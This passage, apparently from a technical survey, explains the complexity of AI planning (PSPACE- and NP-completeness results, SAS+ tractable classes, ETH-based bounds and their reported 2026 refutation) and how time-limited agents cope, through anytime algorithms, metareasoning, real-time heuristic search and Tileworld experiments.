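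Their argument shows that the intractability theorem does not make partial-order planning slow, but it leaves open whether such planning is fast. The total time is the time spent on each unfinished plan multiplied by the number of plans examined, and a planner that uses a faster test may have to examine more plans. Chapman had suspected a similar tradeoff for planners that keep all their steps in a fixed order. These planners avoid the work of checking partial-order plans, but he expected, without proof, that they would need exponentially more backtracking.

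Erol and colleagues found that allowing conditional effects does not change the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists, or whether one exists within a given length. Conditional effects make it harder to check all the orders of a partial-order plan at once, but a planner can instead search through single sequences of actions, where it always knows the current state. Planning is hard even without conditional effects, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete with the fixed effects of ordinary STRIPS operators, even when the problem lists a finite set of all possible facts.

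## How hard it is to decide whether a plan exists

Chapman's undecidability theorems require an unlimited supply of objects or numbers, and his intractability theorem concerns checking plans whose steps have conditional effects. Many planners instead work with a finite set of objects and ordinary STRIPS operators. Tom Bylander and, separately, Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian worked out how hard planning is under those conditions, and their results became the standard account.

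Bylander analysed propositional STRIPS planning, in which the problem lists every relevant fact in advance and the operators contain no variables. Instead of one operator Move(b, x, y), there is a separate operator for every possible move of every block. A blocks world with k blocks has k² + k facts and k³ − k² operators. Three blocks give 12 facts and 18 operators, and ten blocks give 110 facts and 900 operators. A state specifies which facts are true, so n facts give 2ⁿ states, many of which may be impossible. With three blocks, only 13 of the 4,096 combinations of facts are real arrangements.

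Bylander proved that plan existence is PSPACE-complete for problems of this kind. He showed that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists, and that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE.

### Deciding with little memory

A shortest plan never passes through the same state twice, because the steps between the two visits would be useless. With n facts, it therefore has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Storing a plan of that length could take exponential memory, so Bylander used a method that never stores one:

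1. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S to state T, try every state M as a possible midpoint.
2. For each M, use the same method to find out whether a plan of at most N/2 steps leads from S to M, and whether another leads from M to T.
3. When N is 1, check whether S and T are the same state or a single action leads from S to T.

The method starts with N = 2ⁿ, which reaches 1 after n halvings, so it goes at most n levels deep and stores only one midpoint per level. With 20 facts, it stores 20 midpoints of 20 bits each, or 400 bits, plus a little bookkeeping. After checking the first half of a plan, the method reuses the same memory for the second half.

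The recursive method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. At each of the 20 levels, it may try about a million midpoints and make two checks for each, which multiplies to about 10¹²⁶ checks in the worst case. A planner that keeps a list of the states it has reached would explore at most about a million states, but it needs memory to store them. The recursive method is useful for proving that the problem belongs to PSPACE, but it is too slow for making plans.

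### Encoding a machine with limited memory

For the other half of the proof, Bylander translated Turing machines into planning problems, as Chapman had done. Bylander's machines have a tape with a fixed number of squares, rather than Chapman's endless one, so the initial state is finite.

Suppose a machine has the rule "in state q, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state r". For each square i, the translation contains three operators:

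| Preconditions | Fact added | Fact deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is at square i in state q; square i contains 0 | The rule is under way at square i | The machine is at square i in state q |
| The rule is under way at square i; square i contains 0 | Square i contains 1 | Square i contains 0 |
| The rule is under way at square i; square i contains 1 | The machine is at square i + 1 in state r | The rule is under way at square i |

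The goal is the fact "accept", which another operator adds when the machine stops with the answer yes. A plan exists if and only if the machine accepts its input.

The translation is not much larger than the machine. A machine with ten states, two symbols and 1,000 squares needs about 60,000 operators. Every problem in PSPACE has a machine that solves it with a polynomial number of squares, so a fast algorithm for deciding whether a plan exists would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

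No operator in this translation has more than two preconditions or two effects. Planning is therefore PSPACE-complete even with very simple actions. Bylander looked for restrictions that would make it easier:

| What the operators may contain | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| Two preconditions and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number of preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
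| Any preconditions, but effects that only add facts | NP-complete |
| Only preconditions that a fact be true, and one effect | P |
| One precondition, with a fixed limit on the number of goals | P |
| No preconditions | P |

Some combinations are still unresolved. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies planning with operators that have one precondition and one effect. Deciding whether a plan exists in this case is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether the problem is also in NP.

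The polynomial cases are very restrictive. Bylander observed that any interesting domain needs operators that have several preconditions and both add and delete facts, and called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". Of the three polynomial cases, only the one without preconditions looked easy to solve by means-ends analysis, the core method of the General Problem Solver.

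Bylander also argued that a theory of intelligence cannot rely on intractable computations, because living creatures and robots don't have time for them. He accepted heuristic methods where solving most problems is enough, and set them aside only because he was looking for classes in which every problem is easy. His theorems apply to every planning method, including reactive ones, so an agent without an explicit planner faces the same difficulty if it must still answer every problem correctly.

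### A plan with 2ⁿ − 1 steps

Some problems with a short description have only extremely long plans. Bäckström and Nebel (1995), in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*, give an example that works like a binary counter. It has n facts, all false at the start, and two operators for each fact, one to make it true and one to make it false. The rules are as follows:

- Fact 1 can change at any time.
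- Fact 2 can change only while fact 1 is true.
- Any later fact can change only while the fact just before it is true and all earlier ones are false.

The goal is to have fact n true and all the others false. With three facts, writing 1 for true and 0 for false and putting fact 1 on the right, the shortest plan passes through these states:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The plan takes seven steps and visits all eight states. Each extra fact roughly doubles its length. Before fact n can change, fact n − 1 must be true and the earlier facts false, which is the same problem with one fewer fact. After fact n changes, the agent has to reverse those steps to make the other facts false again. If the smaller problem takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 steps, the larger one takes twice that plus one, or 2ⁿ − 1.

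With 60 facts, the problem has only 120 operators, but the plan has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ steps. An agent that carried out a million actions a second would need about 36,500 years to finish.

Like the plans in Chapman's proof, this plan is long but can be found without search, because at most two operators can change anything in any state, and one of them undoes the previous step. Bäckström and Nebel thought such plans had little practical interest because they take so long to carry out.

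The example also shows that deciding whether a plan exists is a different task from producing one. Anyone who understands the counter can tell at once that a plan exists, but writing the plan out takes exponential time because the plan is exponentially long. A proof that planners can't always produce plans in polynomial time may therefore show only that some plans are too long to write out in that time.

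### What each restriction buys

Erol and colleagues extended the analysis to operators with variables, such as Move(b, x, y). They assumed a finite number of object names and no functions. A short description can then represent a huge number of facts. For example, if one kind of fact has ten slots, each filled by one of two names, there are 1,024 possible facts of that kind and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states.

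Their results also involve three other complexity classes. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proof of a "yes" answer may take exponential time. NLOGSPACE is contained in P, and its standard complete problem is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a graph with one-way links.

The table gives the complexity when the operators are part of the input, as they are for a general-purpose planner that accepts any operators a user writes. Bylander had already proved several of the results for operators without variables.

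| Restriction on operators | Plan existence, with variables | Bounded plan length, with variables | Plan existence, no variables | Bounded plan length, no variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | EXPSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No deleting of facts | NEXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No deleting, and no precondition that a fact be false | EXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | P | NP-complete |
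| The same, with at most one precondition | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

If operators cannot delete facts, a fact stays true once an operator has made it true. No operator needs to appear in a plan twice, so if a problem with 900 operators and no variables has a plan, it has one of at most 900 steps. A computer can check such a plan quickly, which puts plan existence in NP. Choosing the steps may still be hard, because making one fact true can block an operator that requires it to be false.

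If operators also can't require facts to be false, no action can block another. A planner can then apply every operator whose preconditions hold, and repeat until no new facts appear. A plan exists exactly when all the goal facts have appeared by then. With 110 facts this takes at most 110 rounds, since every round except the last adds at least one fact.

Limiting each operator to one precondition helps a planner that works backward, because achieving a fact then requires only one earlier fact. The number of subgoals never grows, and without variables the search for each goal fact amounts to looking for a path in a graph.

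When operators contain variables, fixing them in advance greatly reduces the worst-case complexity of planning. The blocks world, for example, uses the same two operators however many blocks there are, so the number of facts grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. Erol and colleagues found that planning with a fixed set of operators is always in PSPACE, and is PSPACE-complete for some sets. A robot usually has a fixed set of actions and faces new objects and tasks, so the EXPSPACE result does not apply to it.

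If both the operators and the list of facts are fixed, planning takes constant time, because there are only finitely many combinations of initial state and goal, and a program could look up the answer in a table. With 100 facts, however, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, so the result is useless to anyone building a planner.

### Plans of limited length

The difficulty of bounded plan length depends on how large the limit k may be. When k is written in binary, 60 digits can express a limit as large as 2⁶⁰ − 1, so even a short input can allow an exponentially long plan. If k is 2ⁿ − 1, the limit excludes no shortest plan, and the problem is the same as plan existence. Bounded plan length is therefore also PSPACE-complete for operators without variables.

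Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete if the plan's length is limited to a polynomial, such as n² steps for n facts. The problem is in NP because a plan that short can be checked in polynomial time. 3-SAT translates into planning with one step for each variable and one for each clause, so the problem is also NP-hard.

When operators have variables, limiting a plan to k steps, with k written in binary, can make the problem easier. Without the limit, the shortest plan may be doubly exponential in length, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The limit excludes such plans, so deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists is NEXPTIME-complete, while deciding whether any plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete.

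For an agent that has to carry out its plan, the version with a polynomial limit on plan length is usually the relevant one, because a plan of 10¹⁸ steps is too long to be useful, however quickly a planner finds it.

Finding a short plan can be hard even when finding some plan is trivial. Suppose a shopper needs 20 items from a street with 30 shops, each stocking some of them. At each step, the shopper either enters a shop or buys an item from a shop already entered. The shopper can get everything by entering every shop. The shortest plan uses the smallest set of shops that together stock all the items, and there are about a billion sets to choose from.

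This is the minimum cover problem, which is NP-complete. Each action in the example has at most one precondition and adds one fact, and Bylander proved that even under that restriction, deciding whether a plan exists within a given length is NP-complete. The problem is hard because one action can help with several goals. A planner that considers each item separately may send the shopper to 20 shops when three would be enough.

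### The blocks world

Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau found in 1991 that goals that undo one another, as in the Sussman anomaly, are easy to handle in the blocks world. Researchers had long assumed that such goals were what made the blocks world difficult. According to Erol and colleagues, Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to actions that help with more than one goal, as in the shopping example.

Finding some plan in the blocks world is easy, because a slightly modified version of it belongs to one of Bylander's polynomial classes. In that class, each operator has one effect and never requires a fact to be false, so a planner can first make true all the facts it needs and then make false the ones it doesn't want. In the blocks world, all the blocks are on the table between these two phases.

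Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard. In one problem, A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can move to its goal position until the other has left. To break this deadlock, the arm has to put one of them on the table first, so the shortest plan takes three moves instead of two.

Here it makes no difference which block goes on the table. In a larger problem, one block may belong to several deadlocks, and putting it on the table can break them all. The planner then must find the smallest set of blocks that breaks every deadlock. With 30 candidate blocks there are again about a billion sets, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

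### Classes that are easy to solve

Bäckström and Nebel looked for restrictions realistic in sequential control, the branch of engineering that deals with sequences of actions in industrial processes. In their language, SAS+, a state consists of variables that can each have several values. One of their examples is a cappuccino machine whose coffee filter can contain fresh coffee, used coffee or nothing.

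Three of their restrictions affect how hard planning is:

- **Post-unique.** For each value of each variable, at most one operator produces it.
- **Unary.** Each operator changes only one variable.
- **Single-valued.** If several operators depend on a variable that they leave unchanged, they all need it to have the same value. For example, one operator can't require a light to be on while another requires it to be off.

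If a problem meets all three conditions, a planner can find the shortest plan in polynomial time. If it is unary and single-valued but not post-unique, a planner can still find some plan in polynomial time, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. If it lacks either of those two conditions, the shortest plan may be exponentially long. Limiting every variable to two values makes no difference to these results.

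The counter with 2ⁿ − 1 steps is post-unique and unary, but it isn't single-valued, because fact 1 has to be true for fact 2 to change and false for fact 3 to change. The agent therefore has to keep switching fact 1 between true and false.

In a unary, single-valued problem, each variable has at most one value that operators changing other variables might require. In a shortest plan, the variable changes from its initial value to that value, if necessary, and then to its goal value, without repeating a value in either stage. With 100 variables of five values each, a shortest plan therefore has at most 1,000 steps.

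The cappuccino machine does not quite meet these three restrictions. Brewing uses up the coffee in the filter and fills the cup, so one operator changes two variables. Bäckström and Nebel say that a slightly simplified version meets all three. The easy classes may therefore suit some machine-control problems, but even a small appliance can fall outside them.

### Which results need an unproven assumption

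Some of these results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm outright, and others do so only under an unproven assumption:

| Planning problem | Assumption needed to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|
| Plan existence for operators with variables that may delete facts (EXPSPACE-complete) | None |
| The NEXPTIME-complete and EXPTIME-complete cases | None |
| Writing out a plan that may be exponentially long | None |
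| Plan existence for operators without variables (PSPACE-complete) | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Bounded plan length with a polynomial limit; the shortest plan in the blocks world | P ≠ NP |

The first two rows need no assumption because EXPTIME contains problems outside P and lies inside the other two classes. But these results apply only to planners that must accept any operators a user writes. For a robot with a fixed set of actions, nobody has proved unconditionally that deciding whether a plan exists takes more than polynomial time.

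P ≠ PSPACE is the safer of the two assumptions, because it might hold even if P = NP. If both held, deciding whether a plan exists would still be intractable in general, but a planner could find the shortest plan in polynomial time whenever a plan of polynomial length exists. The argument that planning takes too long for agents with limited time therefore depends mainly on P ≠ NP.

### Bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

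A problem that is not in P may still be much easier than exhaustive search. For n = 400 facts, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs about a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Both running times grow faster than any polynomial, and results about NP-completeness and PSPACE-completeness do not distinguish between them.

Planning researchers got more precise results by using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which gives 3-SAT an exponential lower bound. This bound also applies to planning if the translation from 3-SAT does not create too many facts. The translation outlined earlier uses three facts for each variable (unset, true and false) and one for each clause, so a formula with n variables and 4n clauses becomes a planning problem with 7n facts. If a planner's running time grew more slowly than exponentially in the number of facts, the time needed to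 solve these formulas would also grow more slowly than exponentially in n.

Under the exponential time hypothesis, 3-SAT remains exponentially hard even when the number of clauses is only a fixed multiple of the number of variables. Bäckström and Jonsson used this in 2017 to prove that, if the hypothesis is true, no subexponential algorithm exists for any of the NP-hard cases in two earlier classifications of restricted planning problems, one by Bylander and the other by Bäckström and Nebel. One case needed a separate assumption about covering problems.

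Aghighi and others showed in 2016 that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists for every problem with v facts in 2 to the power vᶜ steps, for any c below 1. The same researchers constructed one NP-complete and one PSPACE-complete class of planning problems with nearly the same time bounds. PSPACE-completeness is therefore stronger evidence than NP-completeness that a problem is hard, but it does not imply that the problem takes longer to solve.

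Bäckström and Jonsson obtained tighter bounds from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that solving SAT with n variables gets ever closer to requiring 2^n steps as the clauses are allowed to grow longer. If so, no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists in 2^(0.99v) steps, or with any other fixed fraction of v as the exponent, even if each action changes only one fact.

For an upper bound, they gave an algorithm that runs in time 2^(cv) times a polynomial factor, where c can be any constant above 1, such as 1.01. It works when almost every state leads directly to only a polynomial number of others, as in most natural planning problems. If the strong hypothesis had been true, no method could have done much better in the worst case than going through all 2ᵛ states.

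### What the refutation changed

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm that also counts how many assignments satisfy the formula. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians posted simpler versions within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation in November.

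The strong hypothesis is also false, because it implies the ordinary one. All the lower bounds that assumed either hypothesis, including those of Aghighi and others, are now unproven but not refuted.

The new algorithms do not provide a faster way to plan. To use one, a planner would have to translate its problem into 3-SAT, the opposite direction from the translations behind the lower bounds. The usual translation gives the formula a separate variable for each fact at each step of the plan, so a problem with 100 facts and a 50-step plan needs at least 5,000 variables. The saving in the exponent is far too small to make up for this, since exploring all the states directly takes only about 2¹⁰⁰ computational steps. On Computational Complexity, Fortnow notes that translating the travelling salesman problem also creates too many variables.

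OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use, even for 3-SAT itself. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no input that large fits in a computer's memory.

One of the lost bounds, which Aghighi and others gave for plan existence, could be recovered from a weaker assumption. For large n, the new algorithm still takes more than 2 to the power nᶜ steps for every c below 1. Researchers can therefore still assume that no algorithm solves 3-SAT within 2 to the power nᶜ steps for any such c, even when the number of clauses is a fixed multiple of n. The translation into planning would then yield the bound. It would not restore the claim that planning has no subexponential algorithm, because an exponent can grow more slowly than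 v and still exceed vᶜ for every c below 1.

The completeness results survive the refutation, as do Bäckström and Jonsson's upper bounds and one of their lower bounds, which they based on graph colouring instead. They showed that an algorithm for finding shortest plans with an exponent below v/2 would make it possible to colour graphs faster than any method known in 2017, even if each action has at most one precondition.

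## What happens to a planner that has a deadline

The theorems about planning describe how running time grows with problem size, and none of them concerns deadlines. But in 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that, according to Chapman's results, even planners that use levels of abstraction and partial orders "will ultimately turn out to be unusable in any time-constrained system". They thought these results, perhaps more than any others, had led some researchers to question the whole symbolic approach.

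They also argued more broadly that an agent has to turn what it senses into symbols and reason with them in time for the result to be useful. Many of the algorithms for such reasoning are intractable, so it seemed hard to build ones that always finish with something useful within an acceptable fixed time, which an agent in a time-constrained setting appeared to need. In their 2001 survey *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Schut and Wooldridge describe the argument more mildly, saying that intractable reasoning is "of limited value" to an agent that must act in anything like real time.

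The 1995 survey also lists agents with a planner as their main component. The agents in AUTODRIVE planned in simulated traffic, those in PHOENIX managed simulated forest fires, and programs called softbots planned and acted inside the Unix operating system. These examples show that researchers had not given up on such agents, but they are little evidence that the planners were fast enough.

The 1995 claim follows from the theorems only if the agent needs a correct answer to every problem its planning language can express, and if its problems keep growing while the time allowed stays the same.

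### Which problems the agent has to solve

An intractable problem can have many easy instances. For example, buying a list of items from as few shops as possible is an NP-complete problem. A shopper might want 20 items and have 30 shops to choose from. If each item has only one supplier, the planner has no choices to make. If 17 of the items have only one supplier, the planner has to choose shops for just the other three, which gives at most 27,000 combinations. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

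Whether an agent's problems are like this depends on its work. A robot that delivers parcels in one building meets similar problems every day, and its designers can measure how long the planner takes to solve them. A worst-case theorem cannot replace that measurement, and it gives no reason to expect the planner to be fast. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may be unable to tell in advance whether its next problem is easy.

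An agent with a deadline also gains little from completeness. TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists, but a plan that arrives too late is useless. The agent can instead stop its planner when time runs out and do something safe, much as STRIPS abandoned a proof attempt after a fixed amount of effort. Undecidability then makes no practical difference, because the deadline stops even a search that would have run forever. However, the agent will fail on some solvable problems, and it won't know whether a problem it failed on had a solution. That may be acceptable for a robot that occasionally brings a parcel back to the depot, but not for a program that controls a chemical plant.

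Many agents can also accept a plan that isn't the shortest. This makes planning easy in the blocks world, where only the shortest plan is hard to find, but it doesn't help in some other domains, where even deciding whether a plan exists is hard.

### Growing problems and a fixed time limit

Suppose a computer takes a billion steps a second. The table shows the largest input that each of four algorithms can handle with a deadline of one second and with a deadline of ten seconds.

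| Steps for an input of size n | Largest n in 1 second | Largest n in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| n³ | 1,000 | 2,154 |
| 2^(n/50) | 1,494 | 1,660 |
| 2ⁿ | 29 | 33 |

Every algorithm in the table has a largest input it can handle before the deadline. An algorithm that takes n³ steps misses the one-second deadline at n = 1,001, although it is polynomial. Even an algorithm that only reads its input fails once the input is long enough. Requiring an algorithm to finish within a fixed time, however large the problem, therefore rules out sorting a list as well as planning, so this requirement cannot be what makes symbolic planning in particular unusable.

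The third row shows the reverse. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/50) steps is exponential, yet within one second it handles larger inputs than one that takes n³ steps. If an agent never meets a problem with more than 1,400 facts, the exponential algorithm always meets the one-second deadline, while the polynomial one sometimes misses it.

Complexity theory does predict how much extra time helps. Given ten times as long, the n³ algorithm can solve problems more than twice as large, but the slow exponential one can solve problems only about 11% larger. If an agent's tasks grow from year to year, they will therefore outgrow an exponential planner, even on much faster computers. This is a good reason to worry about large problems, but it does not support the word "any" in the 1995 claim.

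Dean and Boddy (1988) drew a practical conclusion from the same observation in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They wrote that for many planning tasks "polynomial performance is not sufficient". They wanted algorithms that compute the best answer they can in whatever time turns out to be available.

### A deadline and a changing world

A planner may have to finish before a deadline, and the world may also change while it plans. Suppose a robot has ten seconds to plan before a lift arrives. If nothing else in the building changes, a plan that is ready after nine seconds is as useful as the same plan after one. But if people are moving boxes around the building, the nine-second plan may meet the deadline and still be bad, because it depends on a box that somebody moved in the fourth second.

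Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines its starting assumptions. A faster planner helps with both kinds of pressure, but in a changing world the agent also has to decide when to stop deliberating and when to reconsider a plan it has already made.

### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

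Dean and Boddy's example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify and react to each object before the object reaches the end of the belt. The longer it analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. If an object stays in view for twelve seconds, and the robot needs one second to predict its arrival and three to grasp it, the robot has eight seconds left to deliberate. It has less time if the belt speeds up or two objects come close together.

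For such tasks, Dean and Boddy proposed what they named anytime algorithms. The robot can suspend and resume an anytime algorithm with almost no overhead, or stop it at any moment and get an answer. The answers improve with time in a predictable way. An algorithm's performance profile is the curve that relates the expected quality of its answer to the time spent, and designers can estimate it by running the algorithm on many sample problems.

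Schut and Wooldridge describe how Boddy and Dean applied the idea to a robot courier that has to visit a set of places. Finding the shortest tour is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. An anytime algorithm starts with any tour, then repeatedly swaps a few links and keeps the changes that make the tour shorter. The courier can set off at any time with the best tour found so far.

A blocks-world planner could work the same way. It would start with the plan that puts every block on the table and rebuilds the towers, then use the remaining time to remove unnecessary moves.

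Not every planner is an anytime algorithm. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds has no plan to return before then, so its performance profile is zero until that moment and constant afterwards. An agent with such a planner needs a default action in case time runs out. Dean and Boddy thought this approach would work well enough where the available time hardly varies, but that such cases were rare. Anytime algorithms are most useful when an acceptable answer is easy to find but a good one is hard to find.

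When several events are coming, the agent also has to divide its thinking time between them. Dean and Boddy gave an algorithm for the case where each extra second spent on an event improves the agent's response less than the second before. The algorithm works backward from the last event in short slices of time, and gives each slice to the event whose response would improve most, among those still to come at that point.

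Suppose one object reaches the end of the belt in eight seconds and another in ten, and that t seconds of analysis give an answer of quality 1 − e^(−t/10) for either. The last two seconds can only go to the second object. The algorithm gives five of the first eight seconds to the first object and three to the second, so each gets five and the total quality is 0.79. A robot that always worked on the object due next would spend eight seconds on the first and two on the second, for a total of 0.73.

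Dean and Boddy showed that this schedule comes as close to optimal as desired if the slices are short enough. Their proof assumes that events happen when predicted, that the responses don't affect one another and that reacting takes no time. They warned that dropping the last assumption could make the problem arbitrarily complex. That assumption does not hold for a courier, because the choice of tour changes how long the trip takes. Some such cases are still simple. If only the total time spent planning and travelling matters, the courier should stop planning when another second of computation would save less than a second of travel.

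### How long to think

An agent may have no fixed deadline and still lose something with every second it waits. Suppose that after t seconds a planner's best plan has quality 1 − e^(−t/10), and each second of delay costs 0.02 on the same scale. The net value of acting after t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t.

| Seconds of thinking | Quality of the plan | Cost of the delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
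| 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The net value is highest when the quality gained from one more second of thinking equals the value lost to the delay. Quality rises at a rate of 0.1 × e^(−t/10) per second, and the delay subtracts 0.02 per second. Setting these equal gives e^(−t/10) = 0.2, so t = 10 × ln 5, or about 16 seconds.

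This planner never reaches a perfect plan, but the agent has no reason to wait for one. After 50 seconds the plan is almost perfect, and by then the delay has reduced its net value below zero. If there is also a deadline at 10 seconds, the agent should plan for all 10, but if the deadline is at 30 seconds, it should still stop at about 16. If each second of delay lowers the plan's value by 0.1 or more, the agent should act at once, because planning never improves the plan faster than that.

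The calculation requires a known performance profile. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a more general rule, which Schut and Wooldridge set out in detail. The agent always has a default action, the one that currently looks best, and it treats each possible computation as another action. The net value of a computation is the expected improvement in the action the agent chooses, minus the value lost through the delay. The agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, and then performs the default action.

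For example, a robot can take route A, which is worth 10 points, or route B, which it estimates at 8. If it studied its map for three seconds, it would learn whether B is worth 12 or 4, which are equally likely. It would then take B if B is worth 12 and A otherwise, so it can expect (12 + 10) / 2 = 11 points, one more than if it simply took A. If each second of delay loses the robot 0.2 points, it loses 0.6 by studying the map, which is still worth doing. At 0.5 points a second it would lose 1.5, so it should set off on route A immediately.

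If B could be worth only 9 or 7, examining the map would have no value, because the robot would take route A whatever it learned about B.

An agent usually cannot work out the value of every sequence of computations because there are too many. Russell and Wefald therefore had it evaluate each step as if it were the last one before acting. This shortcut can make the agent skip a worthwhile analysis. Suppose an analysis takes two steps, each of which lowers utility by 0.1, and the plan improves by 0.5 only after the second. Completing both steps would give a net gain of 0.3, but the agent calculates that the first step alone would lose 0.1, so it never begins.

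Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledged that the assumption does not hold in general, and tested it in the board game Othello. Their program, MGSS*, searched the positions it estimated were most worth examining. It clearly beat an alpha-beta search program that scored positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. In Othello, at least, an imperfect estimate of which positions were worth examining was better than none.

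Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied how to divide limited time between deciding how to solve a problem and solving it. In the map example, a robot that spent four seconds deciding whether to spend three seconds looking at the map would have done better to look at it immediately.

### Moving before the search is finished

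A chess program looks some way ahead, chooses a move and searches again from the new position. Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988), applied the same approach to problems without an opponent. Each move takes a limited amount of computation, so the agent can always act on time.

Korf's algorithm Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*, keeps a table with an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. It repeats the following steps:

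1. For each neighbour of the current state, add the cost of moving there to the estimated distance from there to the goal.
2. Store the lowest of these totals as the new estimate for the current state.
3. Move to the neighbour that had the lowest total.

The estimates for states the agent has not visited come from a heuristic, which can include a search to a fixed depth. Suppose a robot starts in room S, which has doors to rooms D and U. Room D is beside the goal, room G, but no door connects them. From U the robot can go through V to G. The robot first estimates that it has 1 door left to pass from D, 2 from U, 1 from V and 0 from G.

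| Robot is in | Total for each neighbour | New estimate for this room | Robot moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | D: 1 + 1 = 2; U: 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | D |
| D | S: 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | S |
| S | D: 1 + 3 = 4; U: 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | U |
| U | S: 1 + 3 = 4; V: 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | V |
| V | U: 1 + 2 = 3; G: 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | G |

The robot takes five moves instead of the necessary three, because it walks into D and has to come back. If it starts in S again with the same table, it goes straight through U and V.

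Korf proved that the algorithm always reaches the goal if the number of states is finite, every move has a positive cost, the first estimates are finite and the goal can be reached from every state. When the robot leaves a state, it always stores a higher estimate for that state than the estimate for the state it enters. Each trip round a loop therefore raises the lowest estimate in the loop. If the robot kept going round, all the estimates in the loop would rise without limit, and a way out would eventually look better.

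He also proved that over repeated trips the estimates become exact along every shortest path if the first estimates are never too high, the starting points vary at random and the robot breaks ties at random. For a single trip he recommended a version called RTA*, which stores the second-lowest total. When the robot leaves S for D, that total is a better estimate of how far it would have to travel if it came back and went another way.

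Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles, in which numbered tiles move one at a time into the empty space in a square frame. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard for frames of any size. The table gives averages over a thousand starting positions for each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Possible arrangements | Moves searched ahead | States generated per move | Length of solution | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
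| 8 tiles | 181,440 | 10 | 92 | 42 | 21 |
| 15 tiles | about 10¹³ | 22 | 2,622 | 106 | 53 |
| 24 tiles | about 8 × 10²⁴ | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 | about 100 (estimate) |

Korf's program solved its largest puzzle, which has about 8 × 10²⁴ states, in tens of seconds after generating fewer than two million states. No heuristic search had solved the puzzle before, and there was then no practical way to find its shortest solutions. The program succeeded by accepting solutions two to four times as long as necessary. Part of the improvement came from alpha pruning, which abandons a line of search once its estimated total length reaches that of the best line found so far. On a puzzle with 99 tiles, pruning let the program search 50 moves ahead instead of 10 when generating 100,000 states.

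The guarantee may not hold for a robot that cannot undo some of its actions. The robot could enter a state from which it cannot reach the goal, for example by going down a step that it cannot climb. This cannot happen in the blocks world, because the arm can reverse every move. The guarantee also puts no useful limit on the number of moves. The theorems about planning still apply, so on the hardest problems an agent that thinks briefly before each action may need exponentially many actions to reach the goal.

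### The Tileworld experiments

Korf's puzzles don't change while the program plans. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated grid for studying agents in a changing world. An agent moves tiles into holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. The agent earns points for each hole it fills, but a hole may vanish while the agent is planning or on its way.

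The question was how firmly an agent should keep to its plans. Bratman and colleagues had proposed a filter that makes an agent ignore new options that conflict with its adopted plan, unless an option looks important enough to trigger an override. The filter saves thinking time but causes the agent to miss some opportunities.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare policies of this kind. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

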